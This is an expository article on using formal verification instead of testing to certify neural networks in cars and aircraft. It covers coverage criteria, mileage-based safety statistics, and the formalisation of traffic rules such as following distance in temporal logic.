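# Formal analysis in place of testing: checking neural networks against incomplete traffic and safety rules

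## The 2017 proposal and the ideas it rests on

A neural network is a program that gets its behaviour from training, in which an algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers, the weights, until the program's outputs fit a collection of examples. Car and aircraft makers want to use such programs where a wrong output can kill someone, for instance to recognise pedestrians, choose a lane or steer clear of another aircraft. They must first show that the system is acceptably safe, but the industry's established methods for doing this were made for hand-written software and suit trained networks poorly. Formal verification is one possible way to fill this gap. It treats the network as a mathematical function and tries to prove that no input in a given range can make the function break a stated rule.

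In 2017 eight researchers at fortiss, the research institute of the Free State of Bavaria, suggested making such proofs part of certification. In their short paper, *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017), they started from the existing safety standards and considered what a developer would have to add to them. "Certification" here means the approval of a system for a safety-critical use, but machine-learning researchers also use the word for a mathematical guarantee about a single decision of a network, as in *When to Trust AI* (2023).

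### What certification asks of ordinary software

Certification looks mostly at the development process, on the theory that few dangerous errors survive if engineers follow rigorous steps. ISO 26262 is a standard for cars, and DO-178C is one for aircraft software that both the American and European aviation authorities recognise, according to arc42's *DO-178C*. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes the steps for cars. Engineers list the hazards, such as following another vehicle too closely, and set a safety goal for each. They refine the goals into requirements for functions, then for hardware and software, and check each refinement against the previous one. This produces a safety case, a documented argument that connects the finished software back to the hazards.

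Cheng and colleagues see this procedure as resting on a simple principle of getting the specification right and then making sure that the implementation satisfies it. They divide this principle into three demands.

The specification must be valid, meaning that the developer is building the right system. Developers check this with prototypes, design reviews and acceptance tests. The implementation must also be understandable, so that an assessor can follow each requirement to the code that carries it out. Electronic Design's *DO-178C Enhances Safety-Critical Avionics Software Development* explains that in avionics, every requirement needs an implementation and a test, and every line of code must trace back to a requirement. Finally, the implementation must be correct. In practice, developers check this by testing extensively and measuring how much of the program's logic the tests have exercised.

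A trained network fits poorly with all of these. It consists of layers of neurons that turn one long list of numbers into another, so there are no lines of code to trace, and nobody wrote down a reason for any particular weight. The usual measures of test coverage become either trivial or close to impossible to satisfy. Much of the specification is also implicit in the training data. An engineer can look up a traffic rule in a book, but has no written statement of what a million recorded lane changes imply about good driving.

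The most fundamental problem is probably the specification. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, point out that the standard assumes fully specified behaviour, and ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. People seem to grasp such categories partly through rules and partly through examples, so a complete set of rules may not exist. Training data cannot replace a specification, because a specification covers a possibly infinite set of cases, while a data set is finite and nobody can guarantee that it represents the inputs the car will meet.

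In their later report, Salay and Czarnecki estimated how many of the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262 an engineer could still apply without a specification or an interpretable model. They gave double weight to the highly recommended methods. Without a specification, verification and testing each kept about half of their score. With a specification but a model that nobody can interpret, verification kept 26% and testing 97%. These figures rest on Salay and Czarnecki's own judgement of which methods apply, and an engineer can apply a method and learn little from it, which is the complaint that Cheng and colleagues make about coverage. Still, a written specification clearly keeps many methods usable even when the network is opaque.

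### The three additions

Cheng and colleagues propose one addition to existing practice for each demand that neural networks make harder to meet. Correctness is the only demand for which they also remove something, the modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) criterion. MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition in a program's decisions can change the outcome on its own.

| Demand | Existing standards | Change for neural networks |
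|---|---|---|
| Understandable implementation | Trace the specification to the code in fine detail | Add: trace individual neurons to features of the input |
| Correct implementation | Test, and measure coverage by criteria such as MC/DC | Remove: such coverage criteria. Add: formal analysis against safety properties |
| Valid specification | Prototypes, design-time analysis, acceptance tests | Add: validate the data as a new type of specification |

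Relating neurons to features means finding the conditions under which each neuron becomes active. If a neuron responded only when a vehicle was close on the left, an assessor would have something like the traditional link between a requirement and a piece of code. The researchers report that in their case study, deconvolution, a technique for showing which parts of an input activate a neuron, gave them only part of the understanding they wanted.

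If the data are part of the specification, then an error in the data is an error in the specification, so someone must validate the data before training. For a network that suggests driving manoeuvres, Cheng and colleagues want a firm guarantee that the training set contains no risky driving. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has since taken up a related concern in a two-year research project on the approval of machine learning, with the representativeness of data as one of its three main axes.

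Formal analysis covers the other half of the specification, the rules that people can write down. Cheng and colleagues propose using static analysis and symbolic reasoning. Salay and Czarnecki count formal verification among the activities hampered by an uninterpretable network, because an engineer has to understand the implementation to make sense of the results. This concern looks overstated for a rule that constrains only inputs and outputs, because an engineer can read "this traffic situation produces that steering command" without knowing what any neuron does. The concern is more serious once a proof has failed and somebody has to repair the network.

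### "Best effort" claims over a "partially incomplete" specification

According to the paper, certification should yield "(best effort) correctness claims over the (partially incomplete) classical specification". The paper does not define either bracketed phrase, but they refer to different shortfalls, one in the correctness claims and the other in the specification.

"Partially incomplete" describes the rules. A classical specification consists of rules, such as traffic laws and safety requirements, that an expert can state without looking at any data. For a trained network, these rules never define the whole task. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, contrasts this with Alan Turing's 1949 proof that a small program for computing factorials matched the mathematical definition of a factorial. No such definition exists for recognising a cat, so nobody can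 prove that a network does it correctly. It is still possible to state individual conditions that any acceptable network must meet. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki recommend such partial specifications where they are available, and give the example that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall.

Such conditions can be narrow. Albarghouthi gives an example from a network that advises an aircraft on avoiding collisions. The network scores each manoeuvre, and the aircraft takes the one with the lowest score. If the aircraft is flying fast and a slow intruder is at least 55,947 feet away, the score for doing nothing must stay below 1,500. This requirement is sensible, but it doesn't limit the other scores, so the network could satisfy it and still recommend a sharp turn.

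"Best effort" is best read as describing the analysis. The computation can take too long, as it did in the authors' highway case study, where the search for one network's exact maximum ran out of time. The developer must then accept a weaker claim, or none, for that rule. Better algorithms and faster machines can reduce this problem, but they can't make the rules complete, because even a perfect verifier would check only the rules that had been written down. For example, a network that never suggests changing lanes obeys every rule against dangerous lane changes but is useless for overtaking.

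Aviation bodies have moved slowly toward the proposal. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* presents a joint study with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace on using formal methods to assure learned components. The study appeared in April 2023 and, according to EASA's *The research objectives and expected outcome*, identified formal methods as efficient means to meet certification objectives. A dedicated standard is taking longer. SAE International and EUROCAE are drafting it, and their 2025 presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, still names much the same gaps as the fortiss group: engineering driven by data, designs that humans cannot directly understand, and low-level design with no direct link to functional needs. The draft covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use, and it excludes the most critical functions. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists it as a draft with a target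 date of 31 December 2026.

Later researchers also don't expect formal analysis to be enough for certification on its own. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a systematic review of the field which found that no single method suffices at every level of criticality. Formal verification meets some of the objectives, while monitoring during operation and architectural restrictions meet others.

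### Networks, properties and verdicts

To prove anything about a network one needs an exact description of it. A neuron takes the numbers $v_1, \dots, v_n$ from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum $z$ through an activation function. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which lets a positive number through and turns a negative one into zero. In a feed-forward network values travel from input to output without loops. If $x^{(0)}$ is the input, each hidden layer computes

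$$x^{(k)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{(k)} x^{(k-1)} + c^{(k)}\right),$$

where the table of weights $W^{(k)}$ and the constants $c^{(k)}$ come from training. The output layer usually takes a weighted sum and leaves the ReLU out. Verification starts after training, when all these numbers are fixed, and a developer who retrains the network has to verify it again.

For a given input, each ReLU is either on, meaning its sum is positive and it outputs that sum, or off, meaning it outputs zero. The activation pattern is the list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. For all inputs that share a pattern, the network computes the same linear function plus a constant, so the network as a whole is piecewise linear. It is difficult to analyze because $N$ ReLUs allow up to $2^N$ patterns, although many of these may not occur for any input.

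A property is one checkable condition on the network. It consists of a set of inputs $X$ and a set of permitted outputs $Y$, and it holds for a network $f$ if

$$f(x) \in Y \quad \text{for every } x \in X.$$

Albarghouthi calls the condition on the inputs the precondition and the condition on the outputs the postcondition. Verifiers often negate the property and search for an $x$ in $X$ whose output lies outside $Y$. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) explains that any such input is a counterexample, and that the property holds if none exists.

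A verifier can return three verdicts: proved, violated (with a counterexample) or unknown. It is sound if it never reports "proved" for a property that fails. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches "proved" or "violated"; *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) defines completeness the same way. Soundness alone does not make a tool useful, since a tool that answered "unknown" to everything would be sound. A complete tool can still return "unknown" when its user sets a time limit. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but relying on a "proved" verdict requires trusting that the tool is sound.

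Static analysis passes the whole input set through the network at once and computes bounds on the outputs, usually by replacing each ReLU with a simpler region that contains its true behaviour. This avoids the case-by-case splitting that slows exact methods, as *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) explains, but the bounds may be too loose to determine whether the property holds. Symbolic reasoning writes the network and the negated property as constraints, and a solver either finds a solution or shows that none exists. This gives an exact answer but takes more computation.

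### A network small enough to check by hand

Real networks have too many neurons to follow on paper, so a very small one will serve to show each method at work. It has two inputs, $a$ and $b$, which stand for the scaled position and speed of a vehicle on the left. Each ranges over $[-1, 1]$. The output is the leftward speed, in metres per second, that the network suggests to its own car:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b).$$

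The network has two ReLU neurons, with weights of 1 or −1 and no added constants. For $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.6$, the sums are $a + b = 0.8$ and $a - b = -0.4$, so the left-hand ReLU is on, the right-hand one is off, and the network's suggested speed is $0.8$ m/s. The network computes $y = a + b$ for every input with this activation pattern.

The rule is that the car must not move left too fast while a vehicle is there, with the limit at 2.5 m/s. As a property:

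$$y \le 2.5 \quad \text{for all } a, b \in [-1, 1].$$

This is a small partial specification. It does not cover braking or what to do when the left lane is empty, and it assumes that $a$ and $b$ describe the other vehicle correctly. It also constrains only one output at one moment. In *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, Tran, Xiang and Johnson (2020) distinguish checking this kind of constraint from the harder problem of verifying the whole system, in which the network's outputs move a physical vehicle and so change its next inputs.

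The input $(0.2, 0.6)$ keeps $y$ well below the limit of 2.5. A counterexample would be any pair in the square that gives a $y$ above 2.5, and the obvious way to look for one is to try more pairs.

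## Why testing cannot establish that a network is correct

A tester might start with the four corners of the square and its centre. For these input pairs the small network outputs 2, 2, 0, 0 and 0 m/s, all below the limit of 2.5. These five results don't rule out another pair that gives 2.6. The tester could then run a grid of 100 pairs, with ten values for each input. But the highway network in the fortiss case study has 84 inputs, so the same grid would need $10^{84}$ runs and still leave gaps between its points. Testers of ordinary software can't try every input either, so they look inside the program and measure how much of its logic the tests have exercised.

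### What MC/DC measures

MC/DC is the most demanding coverage measure in the aviation standard DO-178B, since replaced by DO-178C. DO-178B requires it only for the most critical class of software. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, explain it in terms of decisions and conditions. A decision is a point where the program chooses between two outcomes based on one or more conditions, each either true or false.

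A hand-written function might block a lane change if a vehicle is alongside (condition A) or if one is closing fast from behind (condition B). Three tests satisfy MC/DC: one with only A true, one with only B true, and one with neither true. Only A differs between the first and third tests, and the outcome changes, so A affects the outcome on its own. Comparing the second and third tests shows the same for B.

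A weaker criterion requires only that each condition and the decision be true in at least one test and false in at least one. Two tests would satisfy it, one with both conditions true and one with both false. Both tests would pass even if the programmer had typed "and" instead of "or". With that error, the car could move into a vehicle alongside whenever nothing was closing from behind.

A decision with $n$ conditions needs at least $n + 1$ tests for MC/DC, whereas trying every combination takes $2^n$. Hayhurst and colleagues cite a count of logical expressions in real airborne software that includes two with 36 conditions or more. For 36 conditions, MC/DC needs at least 37 tests, whereas trying every combination takes about 69 billion and would last about 22 years at 100 tests per second.

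Engineers derive tests from the requirements and use coverage to check those tests. If every requirement has passed its tests but some branch of the code has never run, then a test or a requirement is missing, or the code does something nobody asked for. Finding these problems is the main use of coverage, but it depends on someone being able to say what a branch is for, and nobody can say what most neurons are for.

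### One test or a trillion

Cheng and colleagues argue that MC/DC fails for neural networks in opposite ways, depending on the activation function. The arctangent applies the same formula to every input, with no if-then-else, so a single test satisfies the criterion. A ReLU branches because it treats positive and negative sums differently. The branching possibilities grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so they conclude that MC/DC becomes intractable.

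The first half of this is right, but the second half seems to confuse two counts. A ReLU's branch is a decision with one condition, $z > 0$, so it needs only two tests, one for each outcome. A network of $N$ ReLUs therefore has $2N$ goals, since each neuron must be on at least once and off at least once. The first test meets $N$ of these goals whatever the input, because every neuron is either on or off. The tester can then aim each further test at a remaining goal, so $N + 1$ tests are enough. For 40 ReLUs, the size of the smallest network in the case study, that makes 41. Some neurons may never switch, and it can be hard to find an input that switches a particular one, but there are still only $2N$ goals.

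The number of activation patterns can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. Forty ReLUs allow up to $2^{40}$ patterns, or about $1.1 \times 10^{12}$, and running one test for each at 100 tests per second would take almost 350 years. MC/DC does not require this, because it was designed to spare engineers from testing every combination.

So the word "intractable" belongs to a stricter criterion than the one Cheng and colleagues name. Their recommendation to drop MC/DC survives, though for a different reason: the criterion is too easy for ReLU networks as well. Nor would the stricter criterion settle the matter if somebody could afford it, as the small network shows. It has only four activation patterns, and these four tests cover them all:

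| Input $(a, b)$ | Left-hand ReLU | Right-hand ReLU | Suggested speed $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | on | on | 1.0 |
| (0, 0.5) | on | off | 0.5 |
| (0, −0.5) | off | on | 0.5 |
| (−0.5, 0) | off | off | 0 |

The tests at (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0) alone would satisfy MC/DC. If the limit were 1.5 m/s instead of 2.5, all four tests would still pass, but the input (1, 0) gives 2 m/s, which would break the rule. The output varies within a pattern, so a test in the middle doesn't show what happens at the edge.

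Hand-written code has this problem too, but usually in a milder form. A programmer writes a branch because the cases in it call for the same treatment. That is some reason to expect one test's result to hold for the other cases in the branch, but training gives no such reason for a network's inputs.

### Coverage measures made for networks

Researchers have tried to replace MC/DC with measures that fit networks better. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold in at least one test. Counting the lines of code that tests run is of little use for a network, since every input runs much the same lines, but neuron coverage varies. The 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks.

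Neuron coverage can also be very easy to satisfy. In the small network, the single input (0.5, 0) raises both neurons to 0.5, which gives full coverage at any threshold below 0.5. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) say in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* that a few training inputs can also reach 100% coverage in larger networks.

Their own criteria keep the central idea of MC/DC, that each condition must have an effect of its own. They treat a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as the conditions. Sign-sign coverage, the closest of their criteria to MC/DC, applies to one pair of neurons in neighbouring layers at a time. It requires two inputs between which the earlier neuron switches on or off, all the others in its layer stay as they are, and the later neuron switches too. Four layers of ten ReLUs have 300 such pairs, so an MC/DC for networks need not be intractable.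 A companion criterion, value-sign coverage, covers a case that has no counterpart in true-or-false logic, in which no neuron in the earlier layer switches but a change in their values switches the later one.

Sun and colleagues searched for inputs that would meet these goals on networks of a few hundred to millions of neurons. In doing so, they found errors called adversarial examples, which are pairs of inputs that look alike to a person but get contradictory answers from the network.

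Test sets with higher coverage mostly don't reveal more faults, so a coverage score is a poor measure of a test set even when the search that uses it finds errors. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure*, found that raising neuron coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural inputs and more biased predictions. Sign-sign coverage did no better in a small experiment in *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020). Across 200 test sets of 1,000 inputs each, its correlation with the share of adversarial inputs was −0.54, so sets with higher coverage tended to contain fewer of them. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) reports that significant correlations between several coverage criteria and the number of faults found were rare. Yang, Shi and colleagues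 (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, followed up an earlier comparison in which coverage-driven methods uncovered defects less effectively than methods that follow the network's gradient towards a wrong answer.

Surprise coverage, which measures how far the test inputs depart from what the network saw in training, has a better record. According to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), it correlates with error detection, while criteria based on neuron outputs do not. This is still unsettled, because *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* found no significant correlation between one of its two variants and faults on any data set or model. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) raises more basic objections to a leading newer criterion, from 2023. It objects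 that the criterion is not monotone, so adding a test can lower the score, and that the score depends on the order of the tests.

Much of this evidence comes from tests of image classifiers in which adversarial examples count as faults, so it may not apply to a network that chooses driving manoeuvres. Coverage may also help developers understand and debug a network, which is the use that *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) addresses. But nobody has yet produced a coverage score at which a developer could stop testing and call a network correct.

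### How many miles without a failure

Developers can also test the car without examining the inside of the network, by driving it on the road and counting failures per mile. They must then work out how far it needs to drive.

Suppose failures happen independently of each other at a constant rate of $r$ per mile. The probability of driving $n$ miles without one is then $e^{-rn}$. If a car has driven $n$ miles with no failure, its developer can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below $r$, provided that a car with rate $r$ would have had at most a 5% chance of doing the same:

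$$e^{-rn} \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}.$$

American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven. With $r$ at one in 100 million, the car must drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation made this calculation well known in 2016, using a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to get 275 million miles.

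The minimum test distance, about $3/r$, assumes no fatal crashes. One fatal crash during testing raises it to about $4.7/r$, and five raise it to about $10.5/r$. Safer roads also require longer tests. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) cites an interstate with one fatal accident per 662 million km. Showing an improvement on that rate would take about 6.62 billion test kilometres, ten times the average distance between accidents.

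### What a driverless fleet has shown

Such distances looked out of reach in 2016, but they no longer do. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas. The last column of the table below applies the $3/r$ rule to the human crash rate.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Crash-free miles needed to show a lower rate |
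|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.8 million |

Waymo's fleet has had crashes, but it has driven so far beyond these distances that chance is very unlikely to explain the differences between its record and that of human drivers. It had 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer with any injury. The company did the analysis itself, but peer-reviewed journals have published its methods, most recently in a paper covering 56.7 million miles, and outsiders can recompute the results from crash reports that the company must file under federal rules.

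The figures apply to the places and conditions in which the fleet drove. Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has driven too few miles on them, and none of its cities gets much snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also caution that the cars keep to urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo considers its mileage still too small for a statistically significant result on deaths and gives no separate rate for them. The calculation above supports this, since even a fleet with no fatal crashes would need 300 million miles, slightly more than the 271 million driven.

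### Choosing the hard cases in simulation

Most miles are uneventful, so road testing is a slow way to learn about danger. A simulator can produce dangerous situations on demand, and Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, describe high-fidelity simulation as common practice in the car industry. Waymo used simulation to make a comparison that no affordable amount of road driving would have produced. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and substituted its software for one of the drivers. The simulated car avoided every crash when the software replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

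In *Testing "it" in an open world assumption*, a talk from Toyota's North American research arm, Fainekos (2023) describes the usual form of such testing as a table. The rows are scenarios, such as another car cutting in, and the columns are settings, such as its speed. Each cell records a pass or a fail, or preferably a score. The table is easy to build and shows at a glance whether a new version does better than the old one. Fainekos then questions whether the requirement is the right one and whether the settings are close enough together.

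Correct driving is hard to define. "Never crash" is not an adequate requirement, because another driver can make a crash unavoidable, and many traffic rules concern behaviour that seldom causes one. *A Systematic Framework to Identify Violations of Scenario-dependent Driving Rules* (2021) reports that simulation and road tests checked only basics such as collisions and safe distance. Its tool, which applies formal methods to ordinary driving code, checked two open-source driving systems against 28 rules on crosswalks, traffic lights, stop signs and intersections. It found 19 violations, seven of which could create a severe risk of hitting pedestrians or blocking traffic.

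For the second difficulty, a tester can replace the fixed table with a search. Each run is scored by how close the car came to breaking the requirement, and the search picks the next scenario to lower that score. This often finds failures that a coarse table would miss. If the search finds none, the tester still has to decide how much evidence of safety that provides. With no failures observed, random sampling would put the estimated probability of failure at zero, which is plainly too confident. Fainekos presents a method, Part-X, that divides the space of scenarios and estimates how likely a failure is to remain in the untested parts.

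That is better than a list of passed tests, but it is still an estimate. The gaps between tested conditions also matter in practice. Ghalan and colleagues found preliminary evidence of steering failures at levels of fog or darkness between those they had tested.

### A crash rate and a claim about every input

A crash rate computed from fleet data weights each situation by how often cars encounter it. If a network steers wrongly in a situation that comes up once in ten billion miles, the rate will hardly change. Formal analysis checks whether a property holds for every input in a stated set, so if that situation is in the set, the steering error violates the property however rare the situation is.

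A verifier may report a counterexample that no real road would produce, and a developer who cares about injuries could reasonably rank it below a common, minor fault. A network that obeys a rule for every input may also still crash more often than a human driver. For judging whether driverless taxis hurt fewer people than human drivers do, Waymo's miles are much better evidence than any existing proof about a network. But those miles can't establish that the software will never suggest moving left into another vehicle.

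A crash rate describes only the software versions that drove the miles. Waymo mostly pools the miles from all its releases, since splitting them would leave too few for each. It judges a new release separately, through a safety case, before the release goes on the road and has any driverless miles of its own. The fleet covered roughly 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, or about 4 million a week. If every car ran the new release and none had a serious crash, it would take three or four weeks to show a serious-injury rate below the human one. Showing the same for deaths would take 300 million miles, or almost a year and a half with no further update.

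Miles driven by the old version still provide some evidence about the new one. If engineers have changed little, they have reason to expect a similar crash rate, though this is a judgement about the change and not a measurement of the new version. A proof about the old version does not carry over, so the developer has to run the verifier again after even a slight change to the weights. This takes computing time rather than test driving, and the developer can do it before the new version reaches the road.

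## Turning traffic rules into conditions a verifier can check

Before a developer can run a verifier, somebody has to turn a traffic rule into a set of inputs $X$ and a set of permitted outputs $Y$. Traffic law is a poor starting point because legislators write for human drivers and leave much to common sense. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) gives another reason for the loose wording, which is that courts must be able to judge cases where little evidence survives. An automated car records the traffic around it, so its engineers can use precise rules, but they have to make the rules precise themselves.

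### Silence, vagueness and missing inputs

Some situations have no rule. In a country where traffic from the right has priority, four cars may reach the four arms of an unmarked intersection at the same moment, so that each must give way to the car on its right. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, note that the right of way in such a case may be impossible to determine. Human drivers sort it out by waving. An engineer can either leave the situation out of $X$, which lets the network do anything there without breaking the property, or invent a rule that has no legal authority. People who formalise the law also leave out things that it covers. The Munich group's intersection rules omit pedestrians, cyclists, buses and signals from police officers, and they assume that the car has an unobstructed view.

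Vague rules are a different problem, because they apply but don't set a precise limit. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, the treaty behind many national traffic codes, requires a driver to keep a "sufficient distance" from the vehicle in front. The distance in metres depends on speeds, brakes and reactions, which the treaty doesn't specify. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) has the same problem with junctions, which a car may enter only if it finds a safe gap, and leaves the size of that gap to later work. An engineer can at least choose a number, but any proof will then be about that number rather than the rule's original wording.

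Some rules use terms that are absent from the network's inputs, and picking a number does not solve this problem. Manas and Paschke (2022), in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, give the example "Do not cross the solid line". No sensor directly measures "crossing" or "overtaking", so engineers have to define these terms using positions, orientations and speeds, which they can do only if the network receives the necessary measurements. A highway network that receives only the positions and speeds of neighbouring vehicles has no input for a line marking, so no condition on $X$ can include one. A network that works on camera images has no direct input even for "vehicle".

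Because of these gaps, formalised traffic law covers much less than the law itself. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), which came from fortiss three years after the certification proposal, found no comprehensive set of formalised traffic rules in the literature. The rules researchers have formalised most often are also not the ones behind most accidents. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff cite German figures for 2019 in which keeping too little distance caused 16.1% of car accidents, mistakes over priority 17.6%, and turning, reversing, pulling out and similar manoeuvres 18.9%. The last two groups of accidents happen mainly at intersections, where the rules are more numerous and harder to formalise.

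### A following rule in temporal logic

Most traffic rules are about a course of events, so researchers usually write them in temporal logic. This is ordinary logic, with its "and", "or" and "not", plus operators that refer to time. Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, in *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving*, a 2023 survey, illustrate the main variants with short driving rules. In linear temporal logic (LTL), only the order of events matters. An example is

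$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{pedestrian on road} \Rightarrow (\text{slow down}\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{pedestrian on sidewalk})),$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at all times" and $\mathbf{U}$ means "until". Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds durations, so that $\text{slow down}\ \mathbf{U}_{[0,5]}\ \text{stop}$ requires the car to slow down and come to a stop within five seconds. Signal temporal logic (STL) works with measured quantities such as speed, and it also gives the margin by which a drive keeps or breaks a rule. Under a limit of 30 m/s, a drive with a top speed of 28 m/s has a margin of 2, and one that reaches 33 m/s has a margin of −3. A search for failures in simulation can use this margin as the score that it tries to lower.

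Althoff's group uses MTL and works in four steps. They collect the relevant passages from the German road traffic regulation (StVO), the Vienna Convention, court decisions and legal commentary. They restate each rule in precise everyday language, which lawyers can check. Then they define the terms that the rule needs, and only after that do they write the formula. Their rule on following distance, R_G1, reads in full:

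$$
\mathbf{G}\Big(\text{same lane}(e,o) \wedge \text{in front}(e,o) \wedge \neg\,\mathbf{O}_{[0,t_c]}\big(\text{cut in}(o,e) \wedge \mathbf{P}\,\neg\,\text{cut in}(o,e)\big) \Rightarrow \text{safe distance}(e,o)\Big)
$$

Here $e$ is the automated car, $o$ is any other vehicle within sensor range, $\wedge$ means "and" and $\neg$ means "not". $\mathbf{P}$ refers to the previous moment, and $\mathbf{O}_{[0,t_c]}$ means "at least once in the last $t_c$ seconds". The innermost bracket is true when the other vehicle starts to cut in, meaning that it is cutting in now but was not at the previous moment. The whole formula requires the car to keep a safe distance from any vehicle ahead of it in its lane, unless that vehicle began to cut in within the last $t_c$ seconds. The group sets $t_c$ to 3.

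The cut-in clause is an exception. Manas and Paschke distinguish exceptions, where the rule does not apply or another rule overrides it, from violations. Without the clause, the automated car would break the law whenever another driver squeezed in ahead of it. Other rules need more exceptions. The rule against driving faster than the traffic in the lanes to the left doesn't apply if that traffic is queuing, slow-moving or congested and the car is only slightly faster, if a broad line separates the car from that traffic, or if the car is on an access ramp and traffic on the main carriageway is flowing freely.

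Every term in the formula also needs a definition, and definitions can have unintended effects. A vehicle "cuts in" if it occupies more than one lane, including the automated car's, and is pointing towards the automated car's lane. If it straightens for an instant halfway across and then turns in again, the formula counts this as a new cut-in, so the three seconds start again.

Maierhofer and colleagues checked their rules against recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, almost all from German highways. About 63% of the vehicles always kept the safe distance, 78% obeyed the speed rule, and only 37% complied with every rule tested. The drivers may have broken the law, or the formulas may be stricter than a court would be. It is impossible to tell which from the recordings, because the law gives no number to compare the formulas with.

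### How far is far enough

The predicate "safe distance" still needs such a number. A widely used source for one is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017. Their minimum distance assumes that the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can, and that the car behind takes some time to respond and may even be speeding up in the meantime:

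$$
d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a_{\text{acc}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a_{\text{acc}}\,\rho)^2}{2\,b_{\text{rear}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\text{front}}}\right)
$$

- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear car and the front car;
- $\rho$ is the response time of the rear car;
- $a_{\text{acc}}$ is the most that the rear car accelerates during the response time;
- $b_{\text{rear}}$ is the braking that the rear car achieves at the least after it has responded;
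- $b_{\text{front}}$ is the hardest braking of which the front car is capable.

The first two terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last term is the front car's braking distance, which reduces the gap the rear car needs.

In this example, both cars start at 25 m/s (90 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 1 s and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 25 + 1 = 26 m during its response and reaches 27 m/s. It needs another $27^2/8 \approx 91.1$ m to stop, while the front car stops in $25^2/16 \approx 39.1$ m. The minimum distance is therefore 26 + 91.1 − 39.1, or about 78 m.

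The formula in R_G1 has the same structure, except that it leaves out acceleration during the response. Maierhofer and colleagues chose a reaction time of 0.3 s and braking of 10 m/s² for the rear car and 10.5 m/s² for the front car. With these values, the same two cars need only 9 m between them. The table shows how much each assumption changes the result.

| Assumptions, with both cars at 25 m/s | Minimum distance |
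|---|---|
| As in the worked example | 78.1 m |
| No acceleration during the response | 64.1 m |
| Response time of 0.5 s instead of 1 s | 58.2 m |
| Front car brakes at 4 m/s² instead of 8 | 39.0 m |
| Rear car brakes at 8 m/s² instead of 4 | 32.5 m |
| Values of Maierhofer and colleagues | 9.0 m |

An engineer could defend any of these. A short reaction time is realistic for a computer, and so is braking at 10 m/s² with good tyres on a dry road, though not on a wet one. But the law specifies none of these values, so nobody can prove that "the network keeps a sufficient distance". A developer can prove that the network keeps at least 78 m or at least 9 m, but must then argue separately that the assumptions behind the number fit the roads where the car will drive.

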